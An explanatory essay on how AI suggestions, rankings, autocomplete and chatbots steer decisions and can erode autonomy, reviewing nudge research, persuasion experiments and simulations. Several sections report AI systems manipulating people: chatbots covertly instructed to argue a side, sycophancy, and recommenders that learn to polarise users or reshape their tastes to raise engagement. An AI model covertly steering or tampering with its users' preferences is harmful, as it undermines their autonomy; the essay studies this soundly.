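# Delegating Thought to AI: Steered Decisions, Dependence, Autonomy and Free Will

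## Background: AI suggestions, delegated decisions and the words used for them

Artificial intelligence now plays a part in many everyday decisions. Software ranks the news and messages people see, finishes their sentences, recommends what to buy or say, and increasingly carries out the choice. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask whether people who decide with this help still decide for themselves, and whether they could still decide without it.

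A woman has to answer a message from her brother, who wants to borrow money for the third time this year. An AI system can take part in this small decision at four levels.

At the first level, the system orders the information. Her mail program puts the message at the top of the inbox or further down, and may show a one-line summary ("asks for a loan") in place of his four paragraphs about losing his job. She writes the reply herself. At the second level, the system suggests answers, with buttons under the message for "Of course!", "Sorry, I can't" and "Let's talk tomorrow". At the third, it drafts the whole reply, a kind refusal with a reason, and waits for her approval. At the fourth, it sends the reply without asking her, because she switched on automatic answers some months ago, and she finds out later from the log or from her brother.

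The first two levels are steering: influence on a decision through what a system suggests, shows, puts first or leaves out, whether or not anyone intends the influence. Nobody at the mail company wants her to turn her brother down. But the summary dropped the lost job, and none of the three buttons asks what the money is for, so refusing became a little easier and asking a little harder. The decision is still hers. (Behavioural economists studied such effects long before AI, under the names of nudges and defaults.)

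The fourth level is delegation. She has handed over both the decision and the reasoning behind it. She did this once, in a settings menu, for a whole class of future messages. It counts as delegation because she gave permission. If the program had started answering her family on its own initiative, she would not have delegated anything.

Drafting is harder to classify. If she checks the draft against her brother's message and changes what is wrong with it, she has saved some typing and some thought, and the decision remains hers. If she only glances at it and taps "send", she has delegated the decision, although the message still goes out under her name. The two look the same from outside, because in both she receives a draft and taps "send".

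Engineers have used ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. Newer ladders cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal using the tools available to them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop. The paper leaves open how to design the approver's role to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals", which is the problem of the unread draft.

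Scales for agents begin when someone has already given a system a job, so they have no level for a system that only sorts an inbox. Risks also appear at low levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, lists over-reliance as a risk at level 1 of another scale, by Morris and colleagues.

### How steering turns into delegation

People can move from one level to the next without deciding to. *Digital Normativity* (Fourneret and Yvert, 2019) describes two kinds of comfort that lead them to do so. One is physical, as when a driver on a long road is glad to stop paying attention. The other is relief from responsibility. Fourneret and Yvert give the example of a judge in Belgium who must decide whether to release a prisoner early and has an algorithm's estimate of the risk that he will reoffend. The judge is formally free to overrule the estimate. If the prisoner reoffends after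 she followed it, she can point to the algorithm, but if she overruled it, she must defend her decision alone against a calculation that people think more objective than any human judgement. Such advice makes it riskier to disagree, and Fourneret and Yvert think disagreement could eventually become impossible in practice. The mechanism is plausible, but they give no figures on how often judges overrule such estimates, so the paper doesn't show how common it is.

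Software can become the effective decider even when its user doesn't fear blame. Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017), in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?*, a report for the French data protection authority CNIL, consider a doctor whose diagnostic software is better than she is at recognising certain cancers. French law reserves the diagnosis to her and calls the software an aid. Yet it would be hazardous for her to choose anything other than what it recommends, so in effect the software makes the diagnosis.

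It's not clear that this is a loss, since the patient may well be better off. Fourneret and Yvert respond by distinguishing expertise from the power to decide. A person can decide without expertise, or against an expert's advice, and an expert has no automatic right to decide. In the loan example, a system might predict better than the woman does whether her brother will pay her back, but that doesn't settle whether to lend him money she probably won't see again.

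AI suggestions can also create a feedback loop. Fourneret and Yvert point out that shopping recommendations are based on earlier purchases, without the reasons people had for them, and then influence the next purchases. Suppose the woman approved three refusals in a row because she was tired, and the program learns from what she sends. Its next draft will probably be a refusal too. By the time she turns on automatic answers, a good part of the program's record of how she replies to her brother is text it wrote itself.

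Keeping a person in charge of the last step is the standard remedy, but it works only if that person can fully assess the system's output, as CNIL (2024) noted in a later review of decision-support systems.

### How a recommender and a chatbot arrive at a suggestion

A recommender selects and ranks things that already exist, such as posts, films or products. One example is the feed of the social network X, which has published the feed's code. X (2026) explains that the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere, and that one model ranks them all. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ranking is based on predicted probabilities of engagement, such as liking a post or replying to it.

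In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reader has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If the company counts a like and a reply equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A goes first. If it counts a reply ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B goes first. The order changes only because the company chose a different weight for replies. Neither score includes whether the reader will be glad, an hour later, to have seen the post.

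A chatbot composes new text using a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After the initial training, developers train it further to make its answers useful to people. According to the United Nations panel, this method teaches a model to turn one sentence into many related ones, which lets it write new text, but has the side effect that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. Readers often take confident wording as a sign that the content is reliable.

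Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, which means giving answers that fit the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. If the woman types that her irresponsible brother is begging again and asks what to say, a sycophantic chatbot will write a reply that accepts her description of him. Because he isn't part of the conversation, the chatbot has no other description to use.

### Autonomy, agency and free will

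The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the most careful recent definition of autonomy in this field. It describes autonomy as self-rule, which a person has if she can really choose goals that fit her values and then act on them. Autonomy has two sides, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that her values and motives are her own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

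A program can weaken one of the three without weakening the others. If the woman refuses the loan because a month of slanted summaries has led her to see her brother as a nuisance, her decision lacks authenticity. If the program offers three buttons and no box to type in, it limits her agency. If she has let it answer her family for so long that she no longer knows how to write a hard letter, she has lost competence. Philosophers have several rival theories of autonomy, and they disagree most about authenticity.

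Free will is distinct from autonomy. It is the control over their choices that people need to be morally responsible for them, and people disputed whether anyone has it long before computers existed. A person can act with little autonomy and still be responsible. For example, the woman who taps "send" on a refusal she hasn't read is hardly governing herself in that moment, but her brother can fairly blame her for it.

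Writers on technology also call machines autonomous, usually meaning only that the machines run without a human at the controls. Fourneret and Yvert call this "autonomy of execution", and a machine can have it without having values or governing itself.

### An old worry

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented letters and offered them to King Thamus as a medicine for memory and wisdom. Thamus thought writing would harm both. He called it "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" (Perseus Digital Library translation) and said people who trusted in it would stop exercising their memory. He warned that these people would read a great deal without instruction and seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant.

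Defenders of new technology like this story because writing turned out rather well and Plato himself used it to record the complaint. That is a fair objection to anyone who predicts that a new tool will ruin the mind. But the comparison with AI is not exact. Socrates also complains that written words cannot answer questions and only repeat the same thing, which does not apply to a chatbot. His complaint that writing gives people the appearance of wisdom applies more strongly, since a person can now hand in a fluent argument on a subject without having read about it at all.

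Thamus was concerned with memory, and Immanuel Kant, in his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, with judgement. Kant defines nonage, or immaturity, as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and calls it self-imposed when the cause is a lack of courage and not of intelligence. It is also comfortable, he writes, because "a book that thinks for me", a pastor who acts as my conscience and a physician who prescribes my diet make effort unnecessary. Kant argues that people who begin by not wanting to think for themselves end up unable to, because they have never practised, and that someone who throws off his guardians would jump uncertainly over even the narrowest ditch. He thought this was easy to remedy, since people would learn to walk after a few falls.

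Kant's guardians deliberately keep people docile and frighten them with the dangers of walking alone. An AI system can make people docile without anyone intending it. Fourneret and Yvert draw instead on Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century writer on voluntary servitude, who observed that the first generation under a tyrant knows what it has lost, while later generations serve without regret. The two argue that people come to accept algorithms through habit, without force, which makes the change harder to notice.

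A 2016 law required the French regulator CNIL to examine the ethics of digital technology, which it did through a public debate in which about 3,000 people took part at 45 events. CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017) lists six concerns from the debate, the first of which is "Autonomous machines: a threat to free will and responsibility". In the full report, Demiaux and Si Abdallah ask whether people who gain power by delegating tasks, reasoning and decisions to machines might also lose some of their autonomy and free will, tempted to hand the tiring work of judging to systems they believe neutral and infallible. They mention autonomy and free will together, as if they were a single thing, and much later writing does the same.

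The French report adds two points missing from Kant, one of them about responsibility. At the time, France used a program called APB to assign school-leavers to university places, and it drew lots for some oversubscribed courses. The public was angry at the algorithm, but the lottery was a political choice, and the alternatives were to select applicants or pay for more places. Somebody had made that choice when setting up the program, and the machine's supposed impartiality hid it.

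Small decisions that people don't mind delegating can also have large effects that nobody chose when many people delegate them. Demiaux and Si Abdallah borrow an example from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who imagined turning her rules for feeding her children into a program. The rules called for some variety, as many green vegetables as the children would tolerate, and more leniency on Sundays. The program would be harmless if one family used it, but if millions did, it could push up the price of some foods and ruin the producers of others.

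### The state of the evidence in 2026

Bengio and colleagues say that AI can affect people's autonomy through their thinking skills, how they form beliefs and preferences, and how they act on decisions. The effects vary with the person, the setting and the kind of use. The evidence is strongest for automation bias, the habit of over-relying on automated output and neglecting signs that it is wrong. On critical thinking, they say only that AI use may do harm in some contexts and that the research is at an early stage. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional company, with more loneliness, while others find that the chatbots relieve it or make no measurable difference. Bengio and colleagues also list benefits of AI, such as clearer explanations of medicine and science.

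The evidence on all of this is limited because companies hold the records of how people use these systems, and outside researchers see little of them. Hardly any studies follow the same users for long, so it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how someone makes decisions. Bengio and colleagues say it is highly speculative that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a weaker society.

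Researchers have also not agreed on what autonomy means when a person works with an AI system. One study in the review found that clinicians had become worse at spotting tumours unaided some months after AI support was introduced. Another found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested. The first result concerns competence and the second concerns authenticity, and there is no accepted scale for combining them.

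The United Nations panel came to much the same view in July 2026. It said the evidence on autonomy was still emerging and consisted of snapshots, such as engagement figures, case studies and documented harms. It found no evidence yet on how the effects of using these systems build up over people's lives.

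## How suggestions and the order of information steer a choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They define a nudge as any part of the choice architecture, the way options are presented to people, that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses their example of a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Customers can still get the cake at the same price, but more of them take fruit. Banning the cake or doubling its price would not be a nudge.

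The three reply buttons under the brother's message are a nudge in this sense, as long as the woman can also type her own answer.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. An employer can enrol all staff in a pension plan and let them opt out, or enrol nobody and let them opt in. More people end up in the plan under the first arrangement, although both offer the same two options. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that some of these people never look at the paperwork. Choosing the other option takes time and attention. Some people also read a default as advice, assuming the employer had a reason for it.

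The employer could instead make everyone tick one box or the other. That removes the default, but staff then can't do anything else until they have filled in the form, and few people would put up with that for every setting on a phone.

Nudge experiments measure their effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among people. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools many such experiments and puts the average effect of defaults at d = 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, about 72% of people who faced the default would score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the default had no effect. The figure is rough because it comes from only 14 estimates and has a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00.

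The woman's automatic answers are a default too, since they go out unless she steps in.

### Ranking, omission and framing

Search engines and feeds steer people mainly through the order in which they show items. Yeung notes that someone using Google could go through hundreds of thousands of results but will probably visit only those on the first page or two. Yeung also notes that the most prominent places go to firms that pay for them.

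Researchers often describe the effect with a position-based click model. The model assumes that a person clicks on an item if she looks at it and finds it appealing. Whether she looks depends only on the item's position, and whether it appeals depends only on the item:

P(click) = chance that she examines the position × appeal of the item

Suppose the woman searches for advice on lending money to relatives and gets two articles. The numbers are invented. She examines the first position with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. Article A has an appeal of 0.5 and article B has 0.6, so she would prefer B if she read both descriptions with equal care.

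| Order | Chance of a click on A | Chance of a click on B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| B first | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

Whichever article comes first wins. B would have to be more than 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times as appealing as A to win from second place, but it is only 1.2 times as appealing.

The order also distorts the click data that the search engine uses to rank articles. If A stays on top for a month, A collects 35 clicks per hundred searches and B collects 24, so a program that ranks by raw clicks will keep A on top. To recover B's real appeal, the program has to divide B's click rate by the chance that a searcher looked at B, which gives 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. It can estimate that chance by occasionally swapping the two articles. The company has a reason to do this, because the two articles together get 62 clicks per hundred searches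 with B on top and 59 with A on top.

People may have good reason to start at the top of a list of search results, since they can't read everything and the first result on a decent search engine is usually one of the better ones. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports more general experiments, which varied how well the cues in a well-known nudge, a well-known context effect and a learning task predicted the outcome people wanted. The cues moved choices in proportion to how well they predicted that outcome. If that holds for rankings, people follow the order because doing so has worked, and a company can sell the top place for as long as the other results keep people trusting the order.

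Almost no one looks at items far down a long list, so ranking something there is nearly the same as leaving it out. A summary can also hide information, as when it leaves out the brother's lost job. A person who dislikes a default can find the setting and change it, but the woman has no reason to suspect that the summary left anything out unless she opens the full message. Omission is also hard to study because researchers can't ask people how much they were influenced by something they never saw.

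Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. For example, "asks for a loan" and "needs help with the rent" could both be accurate summaries of the same request. In one closely studied kind of framing, psychologists ask some people which of two options, such as job offers, they would choose and ask others which they would reject. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default* that the answers don't always mirror each other, as they should if people simply preferred one option. The usual explanation is that people look for reasons in favour when choosing and reasons against when rejecting. An option with striking good and bad points can then be picked often in response to either question.

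Koralus warns against seeing framing effects everywhere. Large, systematic ones are hard to find, and experience weakens some of them. For example, people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but this gap shrinks among people who trade a lot. He thinks that for many choices, a wide range of equivalent wordings would give about the same result.

### Hypernudges

Yeung coined "hypernudge" for a nudge that a computer system personalises and keeps updating from data. She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for everybody, even ambulances. Google Maps uses the car's location and data on where traffic is building up to suggest a route, and if the driver ignores a turn, it suggests a new route from her current position.

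According to Yeung, the updating runs in three directions. The system adjusts a person's options in response to what she does and what happens around her. It sends the data back to the company, which can store and use them for other purposes. It also adjusts her options in response to trends across all users. Unlike a cafeteria manager, who can move the fruit once and count what she sells, the system can rearrange a feed for each customer at every visit, and one change to its code can reach millions of people at once. Facebook, for instance, altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in them affected what those users posted.

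Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but she infers this from how they work and doesn't measure it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) measured the effects of four kinds of AI persuasion. All four changed attitudes, but tailoring the message to the person, or letting them discuss it with the AI, had little more effect than one generic message. This doesn't refute Yeung, because tailoring a message once is very different from learning from a person's reactions over months. It is still a reason not to assume, without testing, that personalised persuasion is much stronger than generic persuasion.

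### Doubts about the size of nudge effects

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications on nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.43, which would make nudges fairly effective. Two groups soon objected that this average was too high because journals prefer to publish successes. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

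The corrected average doesn't apply equally to every kind of nudge. Maier and colleagues found evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information or help people follow through on their intentions. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults. Szaszi and colleagues list defaults among the few cases where they would still expect large and consistent effects.

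Both groups also found that effects vary a great deal from one nudge to another, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) bases a defence of nudging on this variation. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The statistical corrections assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, and a curve centred near zero contains about as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work. The corrections therefore imply that researchers found a great many backfiring nudges and didn't publish the results. They may have, but it's also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire, and we can't tell from the published data which explanation is right. Replication Index calculates that the effects that go in the intended direction average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

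The criticism of the bell curve is good, but the new averages show less than they seem to. If true effects averaged exactly zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. A figure of 0.44 therefore mostly measures how much nudges differ.

The blog Data Colada argues that any single average over such different studies is meaningless. For example, one study in the pool found that cafeteria customers ate more when the staff served larger portions, with a very large effect of d = 3.08. Replication Index traced this number to customers who finished their plates. They all got the same score, which reduced the standard deviation that d divides by. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. It also isn't obvious that serving larger portions is a nudge.

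The most useful evidence comes from trials whose results are all on record. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The nudges in these trials raised take-up, such as the share of people who signed up for a programme, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. So an ordinary nudge seems to change what one or two people in a hundred do in practice, though even that might be valuable to a company with a billion users.

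### Autocomplete and ready-made answers

A writing assistant supplies words as well as options. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues started research on how this affects opinions with the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page designed to look like Reddit. A control group wrote without an assistant. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue in one group that social media is good, and in another that it is bad.

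Independent judges then rated every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by d = 0.22 and the critical one by d = 0.19.

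Some paid participants pressed the tab key to accept suggestions and finish sooner, and the fastest writers showed the largest effect. But those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned clearly towards the assistant's side, and participants overall wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. A more serious weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, because they worried that people would then stick to what they had said.

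*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured the tests, some read a list of the same arguments before writing, and some wrote unaided. Compared with writing unaided, using the assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions.

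In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions then shifted towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

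Few people in these experiments noticed the slant. In the 2023 study, 10% of participants called the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% did when it disagreed. In the later study, about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Warnings didn't help either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others just after, and opinions shifted as much as without a warning. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports a similar result for labels on finished texts. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, policy messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-written, although most readers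 believed the label. However, Reed Orchinik and David Rand found in 2026 that a brief lesson in AI literacy gave some protection against political persuasion by AI.

It isn't clear why writing with the assistant changes people's opinions. They may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or adjust it to match. The assistant's arguments may also be the ones that come to mind when the survey starts. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments gradually convinced people, because the slant was already there in the first sentence.

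For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 more sessions. The assistant's suggestions tended to arrive in the pause when writers would otherwise have searched their memory for something to say. They read the suggestion, decided whether they agreed, and built on it if they did. Judging a sentence is easier than finding one, so the assistant's topics displaced topics the writers might have thought of themselves, which is another form of omission. Subjects the assistant brought up were much more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

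People may also keep an AI's version of their writing even when they can see what is wrong with it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 readers judge the writers from the text. The writers seemed more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. When the writers learned of these distortions, they objected to many of them but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

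A chatbot's complete answer steers the reader more than a suggested half-sentence does, because it gives her a position before she has formed her own. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor, since later judgement tends to stay near it. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that the initial idea is his.

This probably helps, but an answer that arrives late still has some pull. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and said whether the group seemed more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched in 32.7% of trials, and when it agreed, in 0.3%. They had already committed themselves, about something they could see with their own eyes, and the AI had a deliberate bias. (How often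 people accept answers that are plainly wrong is a question about delegation.)

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were so out of place that people readily noticed them. It would be more worrying if a company inserted claims subtly, because users might not notice.

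In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this outside the laboratory. They built a chatbot service, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

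Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert effect could be zero by that measure. The researchers only just detected it on a finer scale made from three questions.

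Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up in the chatbot's conversations. The researchers had picked the topic because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI, yet after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. They then added some suggested conversation topics and put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and it came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

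The covert arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimate that effect at 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than other people's. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, added to an answer about something else, while the open one contained 212 words and dealt only with basic income. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, though Velez and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as causal.

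People in the experiment's open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded them. This counts against the common assumption that hidden steering is stronger because people who know they are being persuaded can argue back. The covert group also noticed the steering a little. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried covert steering would lose some customers for a very small effect.

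But the two groups differed in how much argument they got as well as in secrecy. A smaller test in the same project helps to separate these effects. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to some of them and to be balanced with the rest. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found with autocomplete on the same subject. The half-point shift in the later autocomplete study is also close to the shift of 0.49 points on a five-point scale from the open conversation on basic income. These studies used different people and mostly different topics, so the match is rough. Still, a concealed slant seems able to move people about as far as open argument does, provided that they are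 already working on the subject. Concealment helps mainly by keeping people from leaving, and it weakens persuasion if staying hidden requires saying very little.

The same reasoning makes the headline results on open persuasion look less alarming. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In such experiments, the researchers ensure that participants receive the persuasive message. In the last week of September 2026, with congressional elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to company figures quoted by Velez and colleagues.

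A determined company might persuade people more effectively than the experiment did. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept them restrained, and told participants that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company could train the model itself to be more persuasive. However, it was fairly easy to change people's minds about basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and the researchers expect smaller effects on subjects people already argue about. Even a small effect could matter in a close election, since Naaman says 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip one.

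The 1-point result also applies only to remarks in conversation, which can be made only when the conversation offers an opening. A feed or a list of search results can steer people every time they open it, because something has to come first, and a default applies to everyone who doesn't change it.

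## Changing what people want, and not only what they choose

A feed that steers what people click on every day may also change what they like, so that they later choose for themselves what the feed once had to push. This is harder to judge than a nudge, because someone whose tastes have changed may be happy with the result.

### A choice, a belief and a preference

Suppose the woman from the loan example refuses her brother. If her choice is all that has changed, she refused because she was busy and "Sorry, I can't" was one tap away. Her beliefs are the same, and she is as fond of him as ever. If she had an empty text box the next day, she would ask what the money is for.

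If her belief has changed, she now thinks he wastes whatever he borrows, because she has spent a month reading summaries that left out his reasons. She still wants to help him when he is in real trouble, and she would lend him the money if she found out about the lost job.

If her preference has changed, she still refuses even though she knows about the job and has the empty text box, because helping her brother no longer matters much to her. A better layout or summary won't change her answer.

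In real cases, a change in what people believe can also change what they want. A woman who wrongly believes for years that her brother wastes his money may stop caring about him, and learning the truth later may not change that. Opinion surveys also don't separate the two kinds of change well. Someone who turns against basic income may have learned what it costs, or may care less about poverty than before.

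In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how she rates an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. They agree that a new belief shouldn't normally count as a new preference, and neither should losing the desire for breakfast after eating it. But they use one term for all of these because software usually has only clicks and ratings to learn from, and they doubt that anyone can reliably distinguish them using such feedback alone.

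### How a system can gain by changing its users

A recommender's designers can treat a user's taste as fixed, or as something that recommendations change and that then affects what she clicks next. The second view is more realistic, and it creates an incentive to change her taste so that she clicks more. In this example with invented numbers, a feed shows a user one item in each of two periods, and each figure is the chance that she clicks.

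| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral content | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Provocative content | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The user doesn't much like provocative content at first, but seeing it gives her a taste for it. A program that looks only one step ahead compares 0.5 for neutral content with 0.4 for provocative content and shows the neutral content. Her taste stays the same, so the program shows neutral content again in the second period. A program that maximises the total over both periods shows provocative content first, giving up 0.1 now to gain 0.3 later. Nobody programmed it to change her taste, and it doesn't need a concept of taste. It only has to learn by trial and error that sequences starting with provocative content get more clicks.

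The program doesn't have to give later clicks much weight either. If it counts a later click as γ times a click now, provocative content scores higher when 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above one third.

The obvious remedy is to keep the program short-sighted, but a short-sighted program can favor clickbait. Suppose a clickbait headline earns 0.7 now but disappoints the user, so that the next item earns only 0.2. A short-sighted program picks the clickbait, while one that counts both periods sees a total of only 0.9 and prefers neutral content. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also consider a simple case in which a user's taste can change once and never change back. They prove that if the changed user brings in more reward on average than the unchanged user ever could, changing the user is the program's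 best plan once the horizon is long enough.

A system can also change its audience without changing anyone's mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term in its title for changes an algorithm causes in the mix of people or data it later receives. For example, if a feed annoys its hardest-to-please readers until they leave, its click rate will rise because the remaining readers click more often than those who left.

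### Simulations of recommenders and chatbots

A recommender that would score higher by changing what users want still has to learn how to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender for political content and trained it with a standard trial-and-error method. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations from the same side succeed more reliably.

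In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who began with similar tastes, to test how well a recommender that maximised long-run engagement served them compared with a short-sighted one. The researchers scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender whose target included all three scores.

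| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, from users who had come to like things that wouldn't have interested them originally. The third recommender avoided most of this change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree with that description.

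They also built the simulation so that a recommender could gain from changing users' tastes. Simulated users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so a recommender could serve them better. The result shows that a program will find and use such an opportunity if one exists, but not how often one exists with real audiences.

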